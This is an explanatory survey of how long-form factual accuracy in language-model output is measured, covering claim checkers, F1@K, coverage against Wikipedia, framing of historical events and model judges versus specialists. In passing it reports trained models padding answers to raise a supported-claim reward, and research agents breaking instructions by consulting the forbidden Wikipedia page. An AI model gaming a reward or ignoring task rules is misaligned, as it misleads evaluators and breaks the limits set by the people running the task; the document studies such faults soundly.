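Song and colleagues also had people label 320 claims using the search results. They found 55% supported and fewer than 3% contradicted. The evidence for the rest was inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so a claim with that label usually lacks adequate evidence rather than being contradicted. In a separate sample, for example, it rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and that era together. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore.

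### Precision against coverage

In the automated FActScore results, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's 37. Precision doesn't measure this difference. Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B makes 40, with 32 supported. A has the higher precision, 0.90 to 0.80, even though B has 23 more supported claims.

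F1@K, the measure introduced with SAFE, sets a target of K supported claims. For an answer with S supported claims out of T:

P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 40, A's recall is 9/40, or 0.225, and its F1@40 is 0.36. B's recall is 32/40, or 0.80, and its F1@40 is also 0.80. Which one scores higher depends on K. A leads by 0.90 to 0.89 when K = 10, but B leads by 0.89 to 0.86 when K = 11.

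When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), so F1@K can reward guessing. An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. With K = 40, any claim with a more than 18% chance of being supported would raise A's expected score. Precision discourages guessing, since an extra claim would raise A's expected precision only if it were more than 90% likely to be supported.

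Researchers rather than readers usually choose K, the target number of claims. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, which was 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chat requests. K therefore depends on which models are compared and how much they write. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and 56.0 on average. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to length, as the lower-scoring version wrote about 9 sentences per answer and the other about 16. They point out that a short, direct answer loses marks if other models add background that nobody asked for.

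Other papers set K differently. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual, uses K = 100. In LongFact results reported by *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, but sets K to the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target than the median of all claims. VeriScore results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

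### Irrelevant claims, empty answers and missing evidence

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of five published methods for improving accuracy, then used VeriScore to score the resulting models' biographies and their answers to a set of general factual requests. The table gives the results for 490 biographies, with K = 20. In the last two columns, a supported claim earns no credit if a language model labelled it irrelevant to the request.

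| Training method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method was substantially better than no training. FactGRPO's small lead in the last column is statistically significant, but not when K rises from 20 to 23. Amatya and colleagues used a small model and often trained it for less time than the original papers had, so the methods may work better at full scale.

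The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general requests for every model that wrote full answers. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. VeriScore credits such explanations because web pages support them. It also credits near-identical claims twice, in one case two sentences that differed only in "a" and "an".

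FactGRPO uses supported claims as a training reward, and Amatya and colleagues argue that this encourages models to pad their answers. This is plausible because such padding raises the reward, but the results don't clearly show that training increased it. Among the models that wrote full answers, the filter reduced FactGRPO's precision the least on biographies and the most on the general requests. The untrained model also wrote irrelevant claims.

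FAITH has the highest precision in the table because it writes very little. Its training data consisted of short quiz answers, and it replied to requests for biographies with about three words. On the general requests, its precision was 0.78 counting only answers that contained claims, and 0.10 if answers without claims count as zero. These figures imply that only about one answer in eight contained a claim, so the lower figure is closer to what a user would experience.

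Changing the evidence used to check the biographies affected precision, the share of claims the evidence supported, more than any training method that left the model writing full answers. When the researchers used each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the untrained model in the ranking to above it.

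*FactAlign* had reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made little difference. Its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. But a constant difference between counts doesn't affect their correlation, so precision could still have fallen a lot. *FactAlign* also searched all of Wikipedia, whereas Amatya and colleagues used one article per person, which would miss facts recorded elsewhere.

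### The audit of 300 claims

To test VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims from the six models without seeing the labels. They used the same kind of evidence as VeriScore, up to ten search results per claim, so the audit measures how well VeriScore interprets its evidence, not whether the claims are true. Both researchers thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims.

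The researchers agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim in 78% of cases, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The 84% leaves out the claims on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest, so it doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

Where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for the untrained model's biographies, where VeriScore accepted 35% of claims, the evidence would support about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This is a rough estimate, since the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates exclude disputed ones. Still, the 22-point correction is much larger than the differences between the training methods.

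VeriScore can rank systems wrongly if it rejects a larger share of some systems' supported claims than of others'. Song and colleagues found that long claims that connect several facts are especially likely to be marked unsupported. A system that explains causes could therefore score lower than one that lists dates, even if both are equally accurate.

The relevance filter had a similar problem. It was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but 55% of those it removed, so the falls in precision overstate how much irrelevant material the answers contained.

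### Which facts matter

F1@K rewards a biography for having more correct facts, regardless of which facts they are. Min and colleagues describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that mentioned she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Adding correct facts about her clothes would raise its F1@K without filling that gap.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, published in April, also object to setting K from models' behaviour, because the right number of facts depends on what the user wants to know. They build a list of facts that the answer should contain. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s). The program rescales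 both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings, and both equal 1 in the combined score. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

| Fact about Mary I | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
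|---|---|---|---|
| She was queen of England and Ireland | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| An Act of Parliament restored her to the succession | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Antonis Mor painted her portrait | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer with the first and third facts has an ordinary recall of 0.67 but a weighted recall of 0.56 (2.25/4). If it had the first two instead, ordinary recall would still be 0.67, but weighted recall would be 0.94.

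Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on biographies, LongFact and a third set of prompts. The models were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the full list of facts. The researchers also conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This held on the third set, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

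The biography scores are suspiciously low. The best model covered 11% of the listed facts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 8%. Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 35% for the same model with web evidence and 14% with Wikipedia articles, though for a different set of people. The retrieved passages may have contained too little evidence. The list of facts may also be skewed, because they were extracted with a prompt for new insights or "something unusual about the topic". A sensible short biography could easily omit such facts. Other researchers measure coverage against a complete Wikipedia article, where human editors have at least chosen the facts.

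### Vaguer claims

A model can also raise its precision by making its claims less specific. "Alan Turing was born in England" is more likely to be correct than "Alan Turing was born in London", but FActScore and VeriScore count each as one supported claim. F1@K doesn't distinguish them either, so a model could reach a target of 40 supported claims with vague statements.

A vague claim can still be useful to a reader when a more specific one would be wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method called selective abstraction, which replaces uncertain claims with vaguer ones. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score. For every claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions. An uncertain birth date might become a month and year, then a year, then a decade.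 The method selects the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then turns the selected claims back into prose.

To measure what the answer loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database with entries for about 12.4 million people. It lists 20,313 people born in London and 135,340 born in England, so the claim that Turing was born in London scores 0.39 and the claim that he was born in England scores 0.28. Replacing the London claim with the England claim keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the London claim would keep none.

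The researchers compared selective abstraction with deleting uncertain claims, using five models. Changing the threshold in either method changes both the share of unsupported claims and the amount of information retained. Averaged over the range of retained information that both methods covered, selective abstraction had a lower share of unsupported claims for every model. On biographies, the average reduction was 21%, and the largest was for GPT-5.2, from 11.6% to 7.5%.

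These results depend on a measure of rarity rather than importance, so a claim that fits very few people scores highly even if no reader would care about it. The measure still detects a loss of detail that precision does not. An evaluator who reported both could tell whether a model had become more accurate or merely less specific.

### How reliable are experts' labels?

All these methods rely on human labels to show that they work. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026) tested how accurate such labels are when the claims are difficult. PhD-level specialists checked the claims in long, AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. Among these claims, the researchers hid some with known answers. Most of the hidden claims were sentences from the reports with an error added, such as a reversed cause or a false citation.

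Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set (60.8%). Of the 143 claims, 120 contained inserted errors. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 correct claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the errors. This result probably doesn't carry over to birth dates and film credits, because the inserted errors were designed to be realistic and checking one claim in a research report can take hours.

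The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's work. Where the agent disagreed with the existing label, they read its evidence and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, each using a stronger agent. In the first round, the agent's work led specialists to correct a wrong label on 22.4% of the hidden claims and to abandon a right one on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both the specialist and the agent were wrong, and the review fixed none of these.

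Huang and colleagues then used the revised labels to test automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. SAFE judged 55.9% of claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. Roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have beaten both. As in the audit of VeriScore, their main error was rejecting supported claims. SAFE accepted only 41% of these and VeriScore 37%, because the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document and doesn't appear in a search result's short extract.

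The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It judged 83.4% of claims correctly. However, the specialists had reviewed its objections in the last two rounds, so some of the labels reflect evidence it supplied. This gives it an advantage over SAFE and VeriScore, but probably not enough to explain its lead of more than 27 points.

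## Historical overviews and encyclopedia articles: accuracy, coverage and framing

An overview of a historical event can mislead its readers even when a claim checker finds nothing wrong with it. Every sentence in this overview of the Peterloo Massacre is true:

> On 16 August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in St Peter's Field, Manchester, to hear the radical speaker Henry Hunt. Many had practised marching in formation on the moors. The local magistrates, who feared a riot, ordered Hunt's arrest, and cavalry went in to help the constables. A court later jailed Hunt for thirty months. The Prince Regent thanked the magistrates.

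A reader new to the subject would conclude that the authorities had prevented a riot. In fact, cavalry with drawn sabres rode into a peaceful crowd. About 18 people died and hundreds were injured. The crowd had come to demand parliamentary reform, at a time when Manchester had no MP of its own.

The overview is accurate, since evidence supports all its claims. Its coverage is poor because it leaves out the deaths and the purpose of the meeting. Adding "Eighteen people died in the disorder" would improve the coverage, but readers still wouldn't learn who killed them. Balance means giving each fact and viewpoint the weight the evidence warrants. A longer overview could mention every important fact and still lack balance if it spent four paragraphs on the magistrates' fears and half a sentence on the deaths. The passage is also fluent, so readers can't tell from its style that anything is wrong.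 Framing is the overall impression that selection, emphasis and wording create together.

### Wikipedia articles as the standard

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored several of these qualities separately in articles written by deep research agents, programs that use a language model to search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. They used a set of Wikipedia's "Good Articles" as the standard. Volunteer reviewers award this grade after checking an article against six published criteria. Of the Wikipedia articles created between March and December 2025, 304 had earned the grade, and the researchers picked 100 with many references and a detailed section structure. Eleven agents then wrote articles on the same subjects, under instructions not to consult Wikipedia.

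The researchers scored the writing on 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines: 21 on prose, 10 on neutrality and 8 on breadth. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the agent's article with the Wikipedia article and had to pick a winner on each criterion. The writing score is the percentage of these comparisons that the agent won, so 50 means parity with Wikipedia. Eleven of the prose criteria concern words and phrases to avoid, such as "legendary" and "notably", so word choice accounts for more than a quarter of the score.

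Facts had two scores of their own. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted a list of facts from the Wikipedia article. For each fact, a program retrieved the ten most relevant statements from the agent's article, and Gemini decided whether they confirmed it. If F is the set of Wikipedia facts,

coverage = (1 / |F|) × Σ c(f)

where c(f) is 1 if the agent's article confirms fact f, and 0 if the article omits or contradicts it. An agent that confirmed 46 facts out of 150 would have a coverage of 0.31. The second score uses the agent's own sources. If S is the set of the agent's statements, each paired with the web page it cites,

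citation support = (1 / |S|) × Σ s(x)

where s(x) is 1 if the cited page supports statement x and 0 otherwise. Wikipedia plays no part in this score, so a false statement earns full credit if the cited page contains the same error.

The table gives the results, as percentages, for the nine agents that have all the scores. The other two, both open-source, often failed to format their citations properly.

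| Agent | Writing | Coverage | Citation support | Conflicts with Wikipedia | Conflicts with own citations | Cites the target page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 58.33 | 28.83 | 66.98 | 7.62 | 4.23 | 23.35 |
| LangChain (GPT-5) | 53.62 | 20.96 | 67.60 | 10.45 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research | 35.18 | 30.76 | 41.68 | 7.79 | 4.58 | 14.74 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.08 | 25.12 | 57.44 | 9.12 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
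| Grok Deep Search | 28.38 | 20.73 | 60.63 | 11.40 | 4.96 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.38 | 29.21 | 28.27 | 7.74 | 3.04 | 33.77 |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 25.15 | 22.22 | 61.44 | 10.41 | 6.87 | 4.67 |
| LangChain (GPT-4.1) | 20.67 | 7.08 | 7.34 | 24.69 | 2.94 | 1.13 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 19.13 | 22.97 | 37.05 | 9.78 | 4.65 | 0.00 |

Some agents did well on one score and badly on another. LangChain's open-source agent, running on GPT-5, beat Wikipedia on more than half of the writing criteria but confirmed only about a fifth of its facts. Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research had the highest coverage but lost nearly two-thirds of its writing comparisons. Across all eleven agents, the rankings for writing and coverage have a Spearman correlation of 0.49. Across the nine in the table, the correlation between coverage and citation support is close to zero (−0.07). These correlations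 are rough because there are so few agents, but a single overall score would hide the differences between writing, coverage and citation support.

Low citation support doesn't mean an agent's statements were false. The GPT-4.1 version of LangChain's agent seldom cited anything, so cited pages supported only 7% of its statements and contradicted 3%. Perplexity's agent probably cited only some of the pages it had used. Gemini Flash also couldn't open some cited pages because they were behind paywalls. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the citation score as supplementary.

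The conflict rates count outright contradictions. Apart from the GPT-4.1 version, every agent contradicted Wikipedia in 7% to 12% of its statements, and contradictions with the agents' own citations were rarer. Wang and colleagues credit the GPT-5 agent with low rates of both kinds, but its rate of conflict with Wikipedia is the third highest of the eleven. The GPT-4.1 version contradicted Wikipedia most often and its own citations least often, so the researchers suggest that it picked up wrong information from its sources. But it could equally have contradicted its citations least often because it had so few. Wikipedia can also be wrong. Historians' estimates of the dead at Peterloo vary, for example, so an agent that gave a different figure from Wikipedia's could be following a sound source.

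### Is one article the right list of facts?

Coverage is measured against the facts that one article's editors happened to select. An agent that reports other facts of equal importance gets no credit for them, and a gene count has the same weight as a definition. For the article on parasitic ants, which Wang and colleagues examined in detail, every agent included the general definitions but missed precise quantities and specialist terms. Some of those details belong in an encyclopedia article of several thousand words but not in an overview for beginners.

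It's also unclear what a good score would be. If two experienced editors wrote about the same subject independently, they might share 80% of their facts or only 40%. The highest coverage, 31%, would be a much worse result in the first case. Wang and colleagues describe the gap between agents and Wikipedia as a gap between agents and experts, but nobody wrote a second human article on any of the subjects for comparison. The Wikipedia articles may also be less expert than this description suggests, since a Good Article reviewer needn't be a specialist in the subject and Wikipedia has a higher grade, Featured Article.

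Some agents broke the rule against consulting Wikipedia, which further complicates the comparison. The last column of the table shows the share of each agent's statements that cited the Wikipedia article it was competing with. An agent can read a page without citing it, so this share doesn't measure copying. Wang and colleagues removed these statements before calculating coverage, but the three agents with the highest shares still had the highest coverage scores. They may have been better at searching, or they may have used the Wikipedia article to learn which facts to look for and then cited other pages. The filter could also have lowered their coverage by removing facts they would have found elsewhere. The ten-point lead of Gemini-2.5-pro over the GPT-5 agent, which hardly ever cited the target page, is therefore hard to interpret.

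Agents did worst in history, where they won 16.6% of the writing contests, compared with about 29% overall and 56.2% in philosophy and religion. The 100 articles are spread over 15 subject categories, an average of fewer than seven each, so the ranking of categories could easily change with a different sample. Wang and colleagues found that agents did better on subjects with more page views (a correlation of 0.48) and suggest that information about popular subjects is easier to find. The length of the Wikipedia article made almost no difference.

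### A Gemini judge and Gemini agents

Gemini models wrote two of the competing articles on each subject, judged the prose, extracted the facts and checked them. Self-preference could therefore have raised the two Gemini agents' writing scores. A modest bias would be enough to explain Gemini-3-pro's lead of less than five points over the GPT-5 agent, but self-preference can't have determined the whole ranking, since the GPT-5 agent finished 18 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-pro.

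Rejudging the articles with another company's model would have tested this. Wang and colleagues tried six judges, but they compared these judges only with human verdicts on a small sample and didn't publish a ranking of the agents under any other judge. DeepSeek-V3.1's maker had no agent in the comparison, and using that model to rejudge all 1,100 articles would have cost about $26 at the reported 2.4 cents per article.

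Five annotators with PhD-level training compared a sample of ten Wikipedia articles with ten written by agents on all 39 criteria, giving 390 verdicts. They saw the articles in random order and without references. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 83.6% of their verdicts, GPT-5 with 80.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 76.4%. The lowest agreement for any model judge was 72.3%.

These percentages are less impressive after accounting for chance agreement. In the main experiment, Wikipedia won about 71% of all contests. If the annotators favoured it as often, a judge that always picked Wikipedia would have matched them 71% of the time, nearly as often as the weakest judge did. Gemini's 83.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6. The researchers also chose Gemini as their judge because it had done best on these ten pairs, which makes its figure slightly too favourable. They don't report a figure for agreement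 among the annotators. The test covers only the writing criteria, not how accurately Gemini Flash extracted facts or matched them to statements.

### What Wikipedia editors noticed

An earlier experiment used people who write encyclopedia articles. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built FreshWiki, a collection of good-quality Wikipedia articles that were among the most heavily edited between February 2022 and September 2023, and STORM, a program that researches a subject before writing about it. STORM first looks at Wikipedia articles on similar subjects for perspectives that a good article might take. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one perspective might be an event planner's, who would ask about transport and budgets. A language model in each role then questions a simulated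 expert, whose answers come from web searches. STORM turns the conversations into an outline and writes the article section by section.

The researchers compared STORM with a simpler program that searched for the subject and then for each section heading. Both used GPT-4 to write the articles. A model judge called Prometheus scored 100 articles by each program on a scale of 1 to 5. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors rated 20 pairs of articles on a scale of 1 to 7, with two editors per pair.

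| | Simpler program | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, model judge (1–5) | 4.70 | 4.88 |
| Coverage, editors (1–7) | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Organisation, model judge (1–5) | 4.79 | 4.82 |
| Organisation, editors (1–7) | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Named people, places and other entities shared with the Wikipedia article | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Prometheus's scores and the editors' ranked the programs in the same order but differed widely on how good the articles were. For coverage, Prometheus placed STORM 97% of the way up the scale, while the editors placed it exactly halfway, which their rubric describes as acceptable breadth with possible omissions. The researchers had to cut the articles to 2,000 words to fit Prometheus's input limit. They also gave it no Wikipedia article for comparison, so it had little chance of detecting omissions. The editors' ratings are not very reliable either, with Krippendorff's alphas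 between 0.22 and 0.39. The differences they found were statistically significant for organisation but not for coverage.

The editors' comments were more informative than their ratings. Seven of the ten said STORM's articles sounded emotional or lacked neutrality, which Shao and colleagues attribute mainly to promotional web pages among the sources. One editor counted 17 uses of the word "significant" in the article on Lahaina, in Hawaii. Another thought the article on a Taylor Swift album was biased in her favor. An editor of the article on the film *Gehraiyaan* conceded that one sentence was technically supported by a source, but still found it promotional.

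Almost as many comments concerned facts that didn't belong together. The article on Typhoon Hinnamnor, which struck East Asia in 2022, included American opinion polling and links to climate change that the editor thought were not in its sources. The article on an Australian football final contained a long digression about the rock band Kiss. A claim checker would approve true sentences about the typhoon and the polling, but placing them together implies a connection that neither states.

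Some false connections appear within a single sentence, where a checker can find them. For example, STORM wrote that religion had always been the most important part of life in Lahaina, citing a page about religion in Hawaii that never mentions the town. When Shao and colleagues examined the unsupported sentences in ten articles, unjustified links of this kind were the most common error, ahead of bad paraphrases and irrelevant citations. An automatic check found that citations supported 85% of STORM's sentences overall, but that figure gives little indication of the problems with tone and relevance that editors complained about.

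The editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 comparisons, and all ten agreed that the program would help them research and outline an article before writing it. Shao and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date, so current agents may have fewer of these faults. The editors' method is still useful because they could object to faults the researchers had no score for.

### The same events, framed differently

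A comparison of two encyclopedias suggests that framing can change even when the account of who did what stays much the same. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its Grok model largely adapts from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compares matching articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories by mapping the people and groups in them and the relations between them. The maps were largely consistent. The opening sections were also broadly similar in tone, but on some topics Grokipedia used more praise or more language of conflict and blame. The study measures differences, so it can't show which encyclopedia is fairer.

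The two also differ in the kinds of sources they cite. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares their citations, most recently in 200 pairs of articles on core topics collected in September 2026. Academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations in 88% of the pairs, and Grokipedia also cited proportionally less journalism. A citation-support score would not reflect this difference, because a company's press release can support a sentence as fully as a scholarly history can.

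*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested framing more directly. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account promoted by a government or movement. One event is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated the surrounding villages. In the revisionist account, Soviet officials call it a minor industrial accident or say nothing.

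A language model turned every event into 11 requests, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a newspaper article, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a social media post. Five medium-sized models answered all 5,500 requests. Three model judges then decided whether each answer was closer to the factual account. If an answer wasn't, they gave it one of four grades:

1. It presents the revisionist account as the truth.
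2. It mentions the event but omits or softens the worst facts.
3. It treats the two accounts as equally valid.
4. It admits the main facts, with some hedging or small errors.

The Peterloo overview would probably get the second grade, as would an answer that described a genocide as "population displacement during conflict", one of the researchers' examples.

The table shows the percentage of answers that failed the first test. In the last column, the request explicitly asked for the revisionist version.

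| Model | Majority of judges | Qwen3 as judge | Gemma 3 as judge | Revisionist version requested (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 8.3 | 28.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 11.2 | 25.6 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 18.5 | 33.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 28.5 | 39.1 | 96.9 |

Outright revisionism was rare, accounting for 0.8% to 4.2% of the grades for failed answers, depending on the model. Omission and softening were much more common, at 54.5% of the grades for GPT-4.1-mini and 44.3% for Mistral-7B. Grok-3-mini more often presented both accounts as valid, which accounted for 44.7% of its grades. These results support the concern about selection, since an answer that omits or softens facts may contain no false sentence.

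The failure rates are harder to interpret. A sixth of the grades for GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers, and a quarter of those for Qwen3-32B's, were in the fourth category, which is for mostly factual answers. The rates also depend on the judge. Gemma 3 failed more than three times as many of GPT-4.1-mini's answers as Qwen3 did, although the judges ranked the five models in nearly the same order.

Some factual errors have little to do with revisionism. When asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model invented a burst dam that swept away villages. The request hadn't named the Kyshtym nuclear disaster, and the invented disaster was no milder than the real one, so the model wasn't repeating Soviet denials.

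Failure rates also varied with the form of the text. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. A post of 280 characters has to omit most of what happened, and a debate calls for arguments on both sides, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models are less reliable when they write persuasively. The last column of the table is hard to interpret for the same reason. A textbook chapter that repeats state propaganda deceives its readers, but a speech for one side of a debate may only be what the audience expects.

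Comparisons between countries are even weaker. Iran has the highest failure rate but only one event in the dataset, and seven countries account for 84% of the data.

Ortu and colleagues checked the model judges by having five people rate 30 answers. The majority vote of the judges matched that of the people 86.2% of the time. Corrected for chance with Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but less sensitive to uneven label frequencies, this agreement was 0.72, compared with 0.56 among the people. Ortu and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges are at least as consistent as people. However, the comparison favours the judges, because the 0.72 measures agreement between majority votes and the 0.56 measures agreement between individuals.

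A larger limitation, which Ortu and colleagues acknowledge, is that no professional historian helped build the dataset or evaluate the answers. They also acknowledge that whatever they left out of a factual account affects every score for that event. If their account of a famine omitted the government's grain exports, for example, a model that also omitted them would not be marked down. The dataset can therefore detect a misleading selection of facts only where the researchers' own selection was sound.

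### Historians as judges

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, the historian Hutchinson (2026) examined five tests of models' historical abilities. Models' results fell sharply when a test required open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, covered global instead of Western history, or used questions that the models were unlikely to have met in training. In his view, the easier tests measure whether a model recognises familiar material, and high scores on them reveal little about historical reasoning. His conclusion that such reasoning is beyond leading models applies to those available when he submitted the article in November 2025, but his point about what the tests measure doesn't depend on the date.

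Historians could grade complete overviews, which would be the obvious remedy, but no published study appears to have tried this. The closest is *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests exam-style answers. Historians wrote 400 questions about the imperial examinations through which China selected its officials for over 1,300 years, and a separate rubric for each question, with 10,891 items in all. For most questions, the score is the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies, minus penalties for serious errors.

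These rubrics separated models that scored almost the same on older metrics. On the factual and analytical questions, rubric scores ranged from 2.7 to 28.1 out of 100, while BERTScore, which compares an answer with the historians' own, stayed between 70 and 75. Llama-4-Scout had the lowest rubric score but a slightly higher BERTScore than Qwen3-235B, which had the highest rubric score.

Historians marked only 50 answers. DeepSeek-R1, whose marks had an average correlation of 0.77 with theirs, marked the rest. It was also one of the models tested and finished second, so self-preference is a possible problem here too. The low scores are partly due to the instructions. When the prompt asked for professional work, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 13 to 26.

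Even these rubrics contain little about balance. About 59% of the items concern organising facts, and fewer than 1% concern integrating different scholarly viewpoints. Most models satisfied between 2% and 12% of the viewpoint items, their worst result in any category. Gao and colleagues had also discarded questions too contested for stable marking criteria, which made the marking more consistent but removed the questions where balance matters most.

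In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) evaluated longer texts with a test based on the history paper of Poland's school-leaving exam. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote essays of at least 600 words. The researchers marked the essays by the official guidelines, and a trained examiner checked the marks. Seven of the models scored close to the maximum of 15 points.

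Some topics were theses to assess, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. The expected answer was to reject the thesis or accept it only in part. GPT-5.4 agreed with such theses in two-thirds of its essays. Essays that argued for the wrong conclusion scored almost the same on average (14.68 points) as those that argued for the right one (14.69).

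Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay tasks reward fluent writing over historical thinking. A school exam can reasonably reward a well-argued case even when its conclusion is doubtful, but marks given on that basis are almost useless for finding out whether a model's account of the past is misleading.

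## Research reports: model judges against specialists

A research report answers an open question by combining many sources, so judging one well may require knowledge of the field. Specialists are expensive, and most tests of research agents use a model judge instead. In 2026, several research groups compared such judges with specialists. Some found that a judge agreed with specialists at least as often as the specialists agreed with each other. Others found large disagreements, in one case about whether people or models had written the better reviews.

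### ScholarQA-CS2 and five experts

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, tests research agents on computer-science questions from real users. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures, and the final score is their average:

- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. A language model compiles the list of points for each question from a pool of reports.
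- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support the claims they are attached to.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested these scores against the judgement of five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an expert read reports by three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and two experts ranked every set. The researchers split the rankings into 600 pairwise comparisons.

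The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's scores matched their verdicts on 51.6%. Both figures are low partly because ties were allowed. When one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, it counted as a disagreement. Treating such cases more generously raises the experts' agreement to 82.9%. The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's followed citation recall and relevance.

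But these differences among experts don't fully explain the benchmark's errors. On the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, the benchmark matched them only 62.4% of the time. Replacing the judge with other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, made little difference, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51% and 58%.

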